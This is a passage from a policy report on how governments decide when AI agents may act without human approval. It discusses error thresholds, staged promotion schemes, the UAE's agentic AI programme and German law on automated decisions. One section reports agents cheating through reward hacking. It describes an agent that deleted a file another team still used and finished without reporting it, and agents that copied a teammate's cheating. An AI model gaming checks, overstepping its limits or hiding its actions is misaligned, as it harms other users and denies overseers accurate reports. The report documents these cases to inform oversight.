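Each of the six gates in the table either leaves the acceptable error rate to the agency or doesn't address it. Digital NSW asks for a baseline error rate and the DTA asks for success rates, but an agency can satisfy both by measuring carefully, whatever the results.

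Two companies in Singapore's framework describe limits on their agents that they may later relax. Dayos plans to reconsider some of the IT requests it now bars its agent from handling, once better safeguards have proved effective in real use. Stability Solutions, which builds data-verification software, has employees screen outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. It expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. IMDA reports no score at which either company would make its change.

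Governments have good reasons not to set a single error limit for all their uses of AI. An error in a meeting summary wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while an error in a payment can leave a family unable to pay its rent. Even for a single kind of decision, the right limit depends on how often officials make errors. The licensing system, for example, got 1.8% of the harder renewals wrong. A national limit of 1.5% would forbid automating those renewals even if officials made more errors than the system, and a limit of 2% would allow it even if they made fewer.

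There is also little evidence to base a universal number on. Legara and colleagues decline to propose cutoffs or weights because their two cases can't justify them. A figure chosen without evidence could do harm by looking more scientific than it is, and agencies might treat it as a target and stop improving once they reached it.

These arguments count against a single number set by central government, but they don't show that an agency should be free to go without one or to choose it at any time. If the licensing office runs its pilot before deciding what is tolerable, the team that built the system can settle on whatever rate it achieved. Most of the risk also falls on people other than those who judge it tolerable. The office saves its officials' time, but if the system licenses an uninsured electrician, the homeowner who hires that electrician bears the risk.

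Leaving the required reliability unspecified also weakens the idea that agents should earn permission to act. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes moving agents through four stages, from assisting people to acting within governed limits, based on "demonstrated reliability" rather than assumed readiness. The principle is sensible, but 98% reliability is a success if the office needed 95% and a failure if it needed 99.5%, so nobody can tell whether a pilot succeeded unless the office sets the figure beforehand.

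A central body could let each agency choose the figure but set rules for choosing it. It could require the agency to write down separate limits for wrong approvals and wrong refusals before the pilot starts, and to have someone outside the project approve them. The baseline that Digital NSW already recommends would give the agency a starting point. The licensing office might commit to automating simple renewals only if the system made no more mistakes on them than officials do. It might also commit to restoring human approval the first time the system renewed the licence of an electrician with an open disciplinary case.

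## The case for expanding on measured performance

A licensing office could base expansion on measured performance by promising to automate simple renewals only once the system makes no more mistakes than officials do. Capability tests don't sample the cases a particular office handles, and people affected by a public office's mistake usually can't take their case elsewhere. An office should therefore let a system act alone only on tasks where it has already done well on that office's own cases.

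### What capability tests leave out

Voting in the United States is an example of work that depends on local detail. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, registration deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places differ by state, county and precinct, and they change with every election. A chatbot that answers general questions about elections well can still give a voter the deadline from a previous election.

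In 2026 the research firm Dewey Digital tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers copied the wording of popular Google searches so that the questions would resemble what voters ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

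Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Even if Anthropic is right, its reply is a reason to measure each deployment separately. A government office would probably connect a model to its own software through a developer interface, so it too could run a capable model without some of its safeguards.

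Anthropic had run its own test for the midterms, with more than 600 prompts. Two of its models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, and the company concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But a model can search the web and still repeat an old deadline, so the search rate doesn't measure how often its answers are right, which is what voters need to know.

The voting test is limited evidence about government because none of the chatbots was deployed for an election office, and the researchers didn't compare each one's accuracy with its scores on capability tests. Still, these are widely used products from leading companies, and their error rates on the same narrow task differed by a factor of three or more.

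Test scores can also mislead because agents sometimes cheat. One form of cheating is *reward hacking*, which means passing an automated check without properly doing the job. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a related problem in which an agent solves a test task using information it wouldn't have in real work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

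*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent would have passed a test that measured only free space.

Anthropic's models were among the least likely to cheat, yet Claude did badly on voting rules. The two tests may have used different versions of Claude, but an office can't assume that a model that does well on one kind of test will do well on another. Even a model's cheating rate may change in a new setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated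 when the teammate had got away with it. An office that plans to run several agents together would have to test them as a group.

### People who can't go elsewhere

A voter who doubts a chatbot's answer can try another chatbot or call the election office, but an electrician can renew a licence only at the licensing office. Similarly, the families whose child benefit HMRC suspended couldn't move to another tax authority. A company that keeps making mistakes loses customers, so it learns that something is wrong and has a reason to improve. But the licensing office will receive about 100,000 applications next year however badly it handles this year's.

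A public office therefore has to measure its errors deliberately, because it can't rely on falling demand to reveal them. It also has less excuse for learning by trial and error on real cases, since the people involved never agreed to take part.

But people can't escape slow or careless officials either. Suppose that in shadow running the system gets 0.2% of simple renewals wrong, while officials get 0.5% wrong. Requiring an official to approve every file would then make electricians wait longer and possibly lead to more mistakes. Anyone who wants the system's permissions to depend on its performance has to accept expanding them when its record is good, as well as delaying expansion when it is poor.

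### A formula for promotion

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, June 2026) turned this principle into a formula. In their design, an agent has a separate permission level, or tier, for each skill.

| Tier | What the agent may do | When its output takes effect | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe-only | Watch people work and form hypotheses | It produces no output | None |
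| L0, sandbox | Write isolated drafts | After a supervisor has reviewed every one | Advisory |
| L1, draft | Prepare outputs ready for use | After a person approves each one | Approval |
| L2, autonomous | Carry out the skill alone | Immediately, under continuous monitoring | Bounded automated action |

The move from L1 to L2 is the one for which the New South Wales checklists have no separate gate, when an official stops approving each decision. To enter L0, an agent needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Every later promotion has to meet all four of these conditions:

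1. ρ(*W*ₜ) < ρ(*W*ₜ₋ₖ)
2. ρ(*W*ₜ) ≤ τ_corr
3. the share of outputs in *W*ₜ with *Q*(*x*) ≥ τ is at least *p*, if the office has a validated scorer
4. *H*_auth = 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *W*ₜ is the latest *window*, a batch of *N* consecutive outputs for one skill. *W*ₜ₋ₖ is the batch *k* windows earlier. Weber and Taneja set *k* to 3, and the windows don't overlap.
- ρ(*W*) is the correction rate, which is the number of outputs in a window that needed a person's correction, divided by the number of outputs in that window.
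- τ_corr is the highest correction rate the office will accept.
- *Q*(*x*) is an automatic quality score for an output *x*, τ is the lowest acceptable score, and *p* is the share of outputs that must reach it.
- *H*_auth is 1 if a person has explicitly authorised the promotion and 0 if not.

Suppose the licensing office has no automatic scorer, uses windows of 1,000 simple renewals and accepts a correction rate of 1%. Officials corrected 30 proposals three windows ago and 8 in the latest window. The rate has fallen from 3% to 0.8%, so the system meets the first two conditions. The head of licensing must still authorise its promotion. At 240 simple renewals a day, the four windows would take only about 17 working days, which may be too short to reveal rare errors.

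The formula requires a system's correction rate to be lower than it was three windows ago, so a system that needed no corrections then would be blocked from promotion for as long as it stayed perfect. A system with a steady underlying rate of 0.5% would pass or fail this condition mostly by chance. An office could avoid the problem by dropping the comparison once the correction rate is well below its limit.

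By contrast, the system moves a skill down a tier automatically, without anyone's permission, when the skill's correction rate exceeds one limit (ρ_demote) or its uncertainty about unfamiliar cases exceeds another (*u*_max). To return to the higher tier, the skill has to meet the promotion conditions again and receive a new authorisation. These rules are stricter than IMDA's triggers, which lead only to a review.

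The correction rate is harder to trust after a skill reaches L2. People then step in only for exceptions, so they will correct fewer outputs whether or not the decisions are right. ρ_demote would be of little use unless the office kept rechecking a sample of renewals. Weber and Taneja recognise that the rate has a similar weakness before promotion, since a reviewer who has stopped checking also produces a low correction rate.

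Their small trial tested the quality scoring but not promotion or demotion. One language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another graded the answers on six qualities. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear, realistic next step fell to 0.770. A different way of generating answers brought the average back to 0.957. The trial is weak evidence about real work because it used so few prompts and a model as the judge, but it illustrates how an average can hide a low score on one quality.

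### From old cases to live ones

In *Trust Before Autonomy*, Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (October 2026) apply the same principle to agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. A confident but wrong flood map could send rescuers to the wrong place, so they want an agent to gain autonomy in proportion to its demonstrated reliability.

A review of 12 published benchmarks for AI agents found that only one repeated its runs and none measured whether an agent's stated confidence matched its accuracy. On one benchmark, GPT-4o chose the right tool at 67.7% of steps but answered only 9.8% of the questions about optical images correctly. On another, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on solvable tasks but worst at rejecting impossible ones, of which it rejected 17%. The model o4-mini rejected 90% of the impossible tasks but also about 23% of the solvable ones. Newer models would probably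 do better, so the exact scores matter less than how much a model's results can differ from one measure to another.

Angelidis and colleagues propose five stages of testing:

| Stage | What the agent works on | What the emergency service measures | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Benchmark | Prepared tasks, including some with no possible answer | Accuracy, consistency over repeated runs, ability to decline, accuracy of stated confidence, cost per correct answer | Stable consistency, and declining impossible tasks often enough |
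| R2. Replay | Past emergencies, with the images available at the time | Agreement with the maps analysts delivered, whether the cited evidence reproduces each claim, time taken | Results within the service's normal quality limits |
| R3. Shadow | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Agreement with analysts, useful refusals, analysts' time saved | Results that hold across types of emergency |
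| R4. Supervised | Live products that go through normal quality control | Share of products rejected, effort spent on corrections | Few rejections over a set period |
| R5. Conditional | Low-consequence sub-tasks only | Continuous monitoring for drift | The service withdraws permission on any drift |

The replay stage would suit the licensing office. The office has last year's applications and the decisions officials made on them, so it could run the system on thousands of old files before using it on live ones. For a fair test, staff would have to give the system only the records that officials had at the time. Including a certificate that arrived a week after the decision, for example, would make the task easier than the one officials faced.

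So far this is only a proposal. No agent has formally passed even R1, and Angelidis and colleagues know of no published replay or shadow study of an agent in their field. They conclude that the evidence supports only assistive roles, and they leave the emergency service to set every threshold.

### Why 90% can be a poor score

The measure of consistency at R1 is *pass^k*, the probability that an agent gets the same task right in all of *k* independent runs. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and each run is independent of the others, its chance of eight successes in a row is

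0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

The agent would need a success rate of about 98.7% to have a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The same calculation applies to an eight-step job if the agent gets each step right 90% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes along the way.

Testers can estimate pass^k for a task by running it *n* times and counting the correct runs, *c*. The estimate is C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If four runs out of five are correct, the estimated chance of two correct runs in a row is C(4, 2) ÷ C(5, 2) = 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.

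Failures often aren't independent, however. Suppose the licensing system always misreads one insurer's certificates, so it gets the same one file in ten wrong every time and the other nine right every time. Its average is still 90%, but it has a 90% chance of getting a randomly chosen file right eight times in a row, compared with 43% for a system that fails at random.

The office would need to treat these two faults differently. It could catch many of the random errors by running every file twice and sending any file with conflicting results to an official. This wouldn't catch a certificate that the system misreads the same way each time, so the office would need a rule sending files from that insurer's customers to officials. The office can find out which remedy it needs by repeatedly running files with known answers, but not from a single accuracy figure.

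### Permission below capability

The proposal with the most practical use behind it comes from the oil company ExxonMobil. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) rates what a system can do from C1 to C5. This rating limits how much autonomy the system could be allowed. Reviewers then choose the level it is allowed by considering the possible harm, whether staff can reverse the system's actions and who is accountable for them.

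| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Perform a small task when someone calls it | Carry out the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2, "instructions on" | Analyse and recommend | Make the decisions and take every action |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out a workflow of several steps | Supervise, and approve or reverse actions |
| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
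| A5, "mind off" | Make and carry out decisions across an organisation | Set the policies beforehand |

Zheng and colleagues applied the scheme to two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could operate at A3, but the company keeps it at A2, where it only gives advice, because its conclusions are hard to verify independently and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

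These cases show that an organisation can deliberately allow a system to do less than it is capable of. They give weaker support to the idea that a system with a good record should be allowed to do more. Zheng and colleagues say that a company can build confidence at one level and then advance to the next, but they give no error rates for either system and don't describe a case where a system was moved up a level.

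Level A3 is also too broad for the licensing office. It covers actions that a person approves first, as well as actions taken without approval if staff can reverse them or limit the damage. The office could stop requiring approval for simple renewals and still be at A3, so it would need a separate gate within that level.

### A good record on easy cases

A good record on easy cases doesn't show that a system can handle hard ones, though an office might use it to justify automating them. Suppose the licensing system has renewed 60,000 simple licences with hardly a mistake, and the minister asks why it can't also handle applications from electricians with complaints on file. Its record includes none of those applications, because the office sent them all to officials.

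An agent's performance can vary widely even within one field, so its score on one type of task can be a poor guide to how it will do on another. On a disaster benchmark that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, the top-ranked agent got 59.2% of tasks right when the tasks used only optical images, but 17.3% when they combined multispectral images with elevation and slope data.

This is why the proposals expand permission task by task. Weber and Taneja give each skill its own tier. Zheng and colleagues would let single reversible sub-tasks of the oil field system advance while the rest stayed advisory. Angelidis and colleagues allow action without approval only for low-consequence sub-tasks. Under any of these schemes, the licensing system's success with simple renewals wouldn't justify letting it decide cases with complaints.

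The answer works only if the office defines its tasks narrowly enough. If it treats all renewals as one skill, a window of 1,000 might contain 950 simple files and 50 with complaints. The system could get 10 of those 50 wrong, an error rate of 20%, and still meet a 1% limit overall if it made no other mistakes. If the tasks are too narrow, though, each may take years to produce enough cases to judge.

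A reasonable rule is to group cases that need the same records and judgement, and in which a mistake does similar harm. Renewing and refusing a licence would then be separate tasks even though they use the same file. The office should set the groups before it sees the results. Otherwise the project team could group cases in whatever way lets the system pass.

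## The case for letting capability and deadlines set the pace

An office that wants a separate record for every group of cases may need years to collect it, while applicants wait. Supporters of a faster approach want governments to set a deadline, give agents the work that current models can do, and correct problems as they appear.

### What waiting costs

A backlog hurts people even if every decision the office makes is right. An electrician whose license renewal comes late may have to turn down work. A parent who gives up halfway through a benefit form gets no money, and the benefits office records no error because it never made a decision. An office that compares only the AI system's mistakes with its officials' mistakes leaves out the people who are still waiting or have given up.

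*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin, describes someone in this position: a single mother who isn't a citizen, gives birth in another jurisdiction, and needs both housing and urgent health care. An online service for new parents may let her register the birth and apply for leave, but she has to work out the rest herself. The paper proposes that agents put together a service to fit each person's circumstances. Staff now have to design services in advance, and redesigning them around major events such as a birth has cost millions of euros even in Estonia.

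Inside the office, agents would decide cases according to performance targets and send officials only the unusual ones. The example of the mother doesn't fit this well, because her case is very unusual. An agent could help her find the right offices, but under the paper's scheme an official would probably still decide what she gets.

Ilves and colleagues also warn governments against spending heavily just to catch up with the present. Earlier reforms replaced paper forms with online ones but left the organisations behind them much the same. A deadline might force a bigger change. The licensing office, which could otherwise spend two years teaching a system to read insurance certificates, might ask insurers to confirm each policy electronically, so that nobody had to read a certificate. But reaching agreement with dozens of insurers takes time, and a very short deadline could leave the office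 adding an agent to the old process.

Another argument is that offices learn by deploying. The licensing office could not learn from tests on old files whether electricians will start applying on the last possible day once renewals take minutes. Ilves and colleagues concede that there is no playbook for agents in government, and they advise officials to watch companies and copy what works. This advice could equally be a reason to wait, since a government that starts a year later has more to copy.

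*The Agentic State* doesn't settle how much evidence is needed before an agent acts alone. Version 1.0 largely leaves aside AI safety and governance, gives no timelines, and describes itself as relatively optimistic about reliability.

### The United Arab Emirates sets a date

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations are to use agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they implement the new standards. The government also promises a phased rollout based on "continuous performance and impact assessment", but the announcement doesn't specify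 a result that would delay the next phase, as a readiness gate would.

In May the cabinet gave each ministry and agency its own team, led by the minister or head, to carry out the change. These teams set their own targets and indicators, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The cabinet also approved a first list of services to convert and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new joiners. In November the government brought in nine technology companies to support the training, Ata reported in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*.

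In June, more than 300 people from 50 federal entities attended a workshop on putting the plan into practice. The business news site Zawya reports that each entity had to choose one service or operation and launch it within 90 days. The work before launch had three phases, none of them a test: exploring the options, designing the new process and planning its implementation. Participants discussed choosing work by its volume, the number of people it serves, the quality of its documentation and data, and the expected effect on service quality, cost and satisfaction. The reported criteria don't include how often officials make mistakes in the work now, or how often an agent would.

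The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court set themselves a higher target of 75%. TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* lists four stages for the ministry: assessing readiness; building capability; running pilots and launching specialised agents; and rolling out fully. Again, the published outline gives the order of the stages but not the results needed to pass from one to the next.

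### What the first agents do

The government launched its first four agents in May, at a retreat for more than 400 ministers, officials and media leaders. The AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, told them governments that fall behind risk a widening capability gap. Luukas Ilves, lead author of *The Agentic State*, also spoke. The descriptions in the table come from the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*.

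| Agent | What it does, according to the government | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Supports procurement teams and streamlines sourcing | Advisory or approval |
| Tax auditing | Improves data verification and tax reviews | Unclear, probably advisory |
| Customer happiness | Gives customer service staff quick access to information | Advisory |
| Technical support | Manages IT services and helps technical teams solve problems | Possibly bounded automated action |

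Most of these agents seem to assist staff. Yet Dubai Protocol, in an official account of a progress review the same month, describes the programme's goal as models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". Starting with assistants is a sensible way to work towards that goal, but the May launch therefore provides little evidence about automated decisions.

It also makes the 50% target hard to interpret. If an entity can count a service as converted once staff have an AI assistant, it could meet the deadline without letting an agent decide anything. If only independent agents count, the deadline puts a lot of pressure on whoever has to approve them. The strategy the cabinet approved in November calls for models "supported by" agentic AI, which is looser than the April wording.

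Later work has begun to address which tasks agents may take on. In August, officials launched a track that brings agents into policymaking and strategic planning, under the principle "human leads, AI enables". Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) reports that officials also outlined frameworks for classifying tasks, and suggests that the move into executive decisions may test the principle. In September, the programme's national committee published a design guide for services. According to the summary from the UAE Government (2026), AI assistants should carry out "authorised actions", protect people's privacy and provide human support when needed. This limits what assistants may do, but the summary does not specify who authorises an action or on what evidence.

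The strategy approved on 25 November has the most specific targets. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* reports that the government wants to cut the time its operations take by at least half and improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90%. The cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents, and reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant for people who use federal services, due in March 2027. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that 17 technology partners joined FedAI two days later.

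The accuracy target is the closest thing to a performance condition, but the announcement gives no baseline for it. An office that already gets 99% of its decisions right can't become 90% more accurate. If the target means 90% fewer errors, that office would have to cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, which is very demanding. But the target applies to the government's output as a whole, so it wouldn't stop a particular agent from going live with a higher error rate.

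None of these official announcements and summaries gives a maximum error rate that an agent must meet before it acts alone. The cabinet left targets and indicators to teams in individual entities, so some entities may have set a rate without publishing it. But those teams answer to leaders whom the government will judge partly on speed, so the teams are poorly placed to choose a strict limit.

### Scoring 70 government functions

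Governments that want to move quickly still have to decide where to start. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, offers a way to choose by rating *functions*, which are recurring pieces of work that many departments share, such as processing payments. A team of specialists scored 70 functions on nine criteria, and practitioners reviewed the scores.

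Three of the criteria measure *potential*:

- whether software can do the work without human judgement
- whether the work needs an agent or only simpler automation
- whether there is enough of it, or it matters enough, to justify the investment

The other six measure *complexity*:

- the quality and accessibility of the data
- the difficulty of connecting existing systems
- likely resistance from staff and managers
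- the risk of bias, unfairness or harm
- how severe errors would be, and whether staff could reverse them
- the sensitivity of the information

The readiness score is potential minus complexity. The ten highest-scoring functions are classed as high readiness, the next 25 as medium and the other 35 as low. The World Economic Forum concludes that 50% of the functions combine significant potential with manageable complexity.

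That figure may only reflect how the framework groups functions. It labels the groups as the top 14%, the next 36% and the bottom 50%. If the cut-offs are ranks, as these labels suggest, half the functions would have come out as promising whatever they scored. The ranking can help a government choose what to try first, but it doesn't show that half of government work is ready for agents or support a 50% target.

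An office may also find its work split between the high, medium and low readiness groups. Renewing a licence, for example, involves validating documents (ranked 7th), issuing the licence (18th), taking in the application (34th) and assessing eligibility (61st). The function ranked 18th covers both issuing and suspending licences, so it has the same flaw as GovStack's tiers, which group granting with refusing. The framework's nine criteria describe the work and its setting. None measures how often an agent gets the work wrong, so a government would still have to test the agent.

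The World Economic Forum warns that delay can leave a government dependent on outside products that don't suit local needs, but that haste can produce scattered pilots that use up money and confidence. It recommends that governments adapt the scores to local conditions, test before scaling up, and keep agents within narrow mandates, saying that an agent's autonomy "must be intentionally limited".

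Capgemini sells technology consulting, so it stands to gain if governments buy agents. The evidence of demand comes from its own survey of 350 public-sector organisations, 90% of which planned to "explore or deploy" agentic AI within two to three years, though exploring commits an organisation to very little. But the framework also includes points that a sales brochure would probably leave out. It rates half of all functions as poor places to start, and it quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that organisations will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027.

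The framework isn't independent evidence for the Emirates programme either. Mohamed Bin Taliah, who leads the programme's work on services, co-signed one of the framework's forewords. According to Al Jundi's *World Economic Forum Highlights UAE Model for Agentic AI in Government Transformation*, the Emirati side then presented the framework as a new international endorsement.

### How quickly test results go out of date

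The strongest argument against slow gates is probably the speed of AI progress. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a 2.5% success rate for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

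If the licensing office had tested an agent in October 2025, found it hopeless and decided to test again in two years, its evidence would have been badly out of date within thirteen months. A gate that requires a year of data has a similar problem, because by the time the office has the data, it may no longer want to use the model it tested.

These scores measure capability, and freelance projects differ from licence renewals. Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short on nearly six projects in ten. More importantly, good results go out of date just as bad ones do. The office's evidence of safety also comes from last year's model, and a better model may fail differently.

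Suppose the old model would get 300 of the 60,000 simple renewals wrong, 250 of them because it misreads one insurer's certificates. The office knows this and sends that insurer's customers to officials, who catch all 250 errors, leaving 50. A new model reads those certificates correctly but sometimes accepts a quotation for insurance as proof of it. It would get 150 renewals wrong, spread across all the other insurers, so officials would catch none of them. Three times as many wrong renewals would get through, even though the new model makes half as many errors.

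The office would therefore have to retest after changing models, but it could still use its old files with known answers, its figures for officials' errors and its rehearsed rollback plan. An office that keeps these ready can test a new model in days or weeks, which answers much of the complaint that gates can't keep up.

### What three months of waiting would cost

The licensing office can estimate the losses a gate would cause by delaying automation. Suppose officials currently approve every renewal, and the office is considering three months of independent checks before it lets the system handle simple cases alone. About 15,000 simple applications will arrive in that time. Suppose also that each approval takes an official two minutes, and that one applicant in 100 loses three days' work because the renewal comes late, which automatic renewal would prevent.

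If the office waited, electricians would then lose 450 days of work and the office would lose 500 hours, enough time to process 3,000 harder applications at ten minutes each. Waiting could lead to more errors or fewer, because officials get 0.5% of these cases wrong and the office doesn't yet know how often the system would.

| The system's true error rate | Wrong renewals if the office waits | Wrong renewals if it starts now |
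|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 75 | 30 |
| 2% | 75 | 300 |

Waiting causes 45 extra mistakes if the system is good and prevents 225 if it is bad. Judged by mistakes alone, waiting is the better choice if the office thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the system is bad. The lost working days favour starting sooner, but how much they should count depends on the harm an uninsured electrician can cause, which is usually nothing but could occasionally be a house fire with nobody to pay for the damage.

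The office could take a middle course by letting the system renew 60 of the 240 simple licences that arrive each day and having officials check all 60 the next morning. The 60 electricians would get their licences at once, the office would collect its evidence, and most wrong renewals would last only a day. The checks would take as long as approvals do now, so officials would save no time. This approach would be a bad way to test a system that stops benefits, because its mistakes are harder to undo.

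Some harms from delay also have simpler remedies. A rule that keeps an old licence valid until the office decides on the new one would save nearly all of the 450 lost days without AI, though some uninsured electricians would keep working for a few more weeks. The case for speed is stronger where no such rule would help, as with the parent who never finished the benefit form. An agent could notice that she had stopped halfway and offer her a call, as Ilves and colleagues suggest, and it wouldn't need permission to decide her claim.

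## The case for limits set by law and the kind of decision

Refusing a parent's benefit claim requires a legal power that helping her fill in the form does not. Supporters of the third view want officials to keep making some decisions of this kind, however few mistakes an automated system makes. They argue that a government owes people a decision-maker with lawful authority, reasons they can check and a chance to be heard, as well as a correct result.

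Acting on this view can do serious harm. Suppose 5,000 electricians a year deserve a licence but have complicated files. Officials wrongly refuse 50 of them, and shadow running suggests that the system would wrongly refuse only 10. Anyone who still wants officials to decide has to explain why 40 more people a year should be wrongly refused a licence.

### Authority, reasons and a hearing

An official can refuse a licence only because a law gives the licensing office the power to do so. The office can't hand that power to software just because the software is accurate. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that the law should define an AI system's capabilities in some detail before a public body uses it to make decisions. This is an argument for legislation rather than a permanent ban, because a parliament could pass a law that lets software refuse licences.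 Having a person sign a decision doesn't make it lawful if the legal authority is missing. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, was unlawful because of how it calculated people's debts, regardless of who signed the letters.

Reasons help people find mistakes. If an electrician learns that the office refused her because her insurance expired on 3 March, she can point out that 3 March is the issue date. She couldn't spot that error if the office told her only that she "did not meet the required standard". Galetta and Hofmann therefore want detailed reasoning, especially about the information and data behind a decision, and see it as a precondition for any human review.

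A language model can give a plausible reason for its output that played no part in producing it. Officials sometimes do the same when they decide on instinct and justify the decision afterwards. An office can avoid this by, for example, having an ordinary program compare the dates, refuse only when the policy has expired, and state that reason in the refusal letter. The need to give reasons is therefore a strong objection to a model that weighs dozens of factors in a way nobody can reconstruct, but a much weaker objection to a short list of rules.

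A hearing lets people add facts that the office doesn't have, such as that an insurer collapsed last week and a new policy starts tomorrow. People need to be given reasons first, because they can't answer a case they don't know. Ljungholm (2026) argues in the *Athens Journal of Law* that the right to be heard becomes "formal, not real" without access to the basis of a decision. An automated process could give people a month to respond before it stopped any money, as HMRC's restarted checks did. But an official has to be available to understand unexpected answers and act on them. Having officials handle only the objections is much less work than having them decide every file.

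A well-designed automated process could therefore meet all three demands in many cases. The best argument for a firm limit concerns decisions that the law leaves to judgement. Suppose the office may refuse anyone who isn't "fit and proper", and an electrician has a six-year-old conviction for theft. Two careful officials could disagree, and nothing in the file would settle which of them was right. Shadow running might show that the system agrees with officials 95% of the time, but that figure wouldn't measure accuracy. If a question has no agreed answer, the system has no error rate for a readiness gate to test, and someone still has to make the decision and justify it to the electrician.

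### Germany and Finland separate rules from judgement

Bremen's state constitution has declared since 1947 that "Man outranks technology and machines". Germany's federal limit is more precise. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only under these conditions:

- a legal provision permits it
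- the authority has no *discretion*, meaning a choice between lawful outcomes
- the authority has no *margin of assessment*, meaning room to judge for itself whether a case meets a legal condition

Germany introduced the rule in 2017. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that it makes the legislature, not the agency, responsible for choosing which procedures are suitable. They found only a few practical examples, such as vehicle registration and broadcasting fee notices. A separate provision for the fee notices, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), allows full automation and repeats the ban on discretion.

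Under this rule, the licensing office would need a law that permits automatic renewals and entitles every electrician who meets the listed conditions to one. If the law left renewal to officials' discretion, the office couldn't automate even approvals, because Section 35a makes no exception for favourable decisions.

The boundary isn't always clear. A phrase such as "prevailing public interest" may give an authority no discretion, because a court can fully review how the authority applied it, yet still be too vague for software to apply. In other cases the law grants discretion but the facts leave only one lawful outcome, and automation may then be allowed. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call it a borderline case when an authority limits its own discretion through internal rules. If the licensing office ordered staff to refuse everyone with a theft conviction from the past ten years, software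 could easily apply the order, but only because the office had removed the individual judgement that the limit on automation was supposed to protect.

Other German rules are looser. Tax offices can automate assessments unless a case gives them a reason to involve an official. A risk management system flags unusual returns, staff check others at random, and taxpayers can ask for a person to handle their case in a special section of the return. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 drops the conditions in section 35a and instead requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for "appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness" and to offer advice and hearings offline.

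German law is less strict about hearings than about discretion. Since 1976 it has let authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions with automated help, an exception that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think needs revision. Since 2017, authorities that automate decisions have had to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated procedure would miss.

An office that breaks section 35a acts unlawfully, though its decision usually remains valid until someone challenges it. If the decision needed discretion, it may be void from the start, so an electrician whose licence was improperly automated might never have held a valid one.

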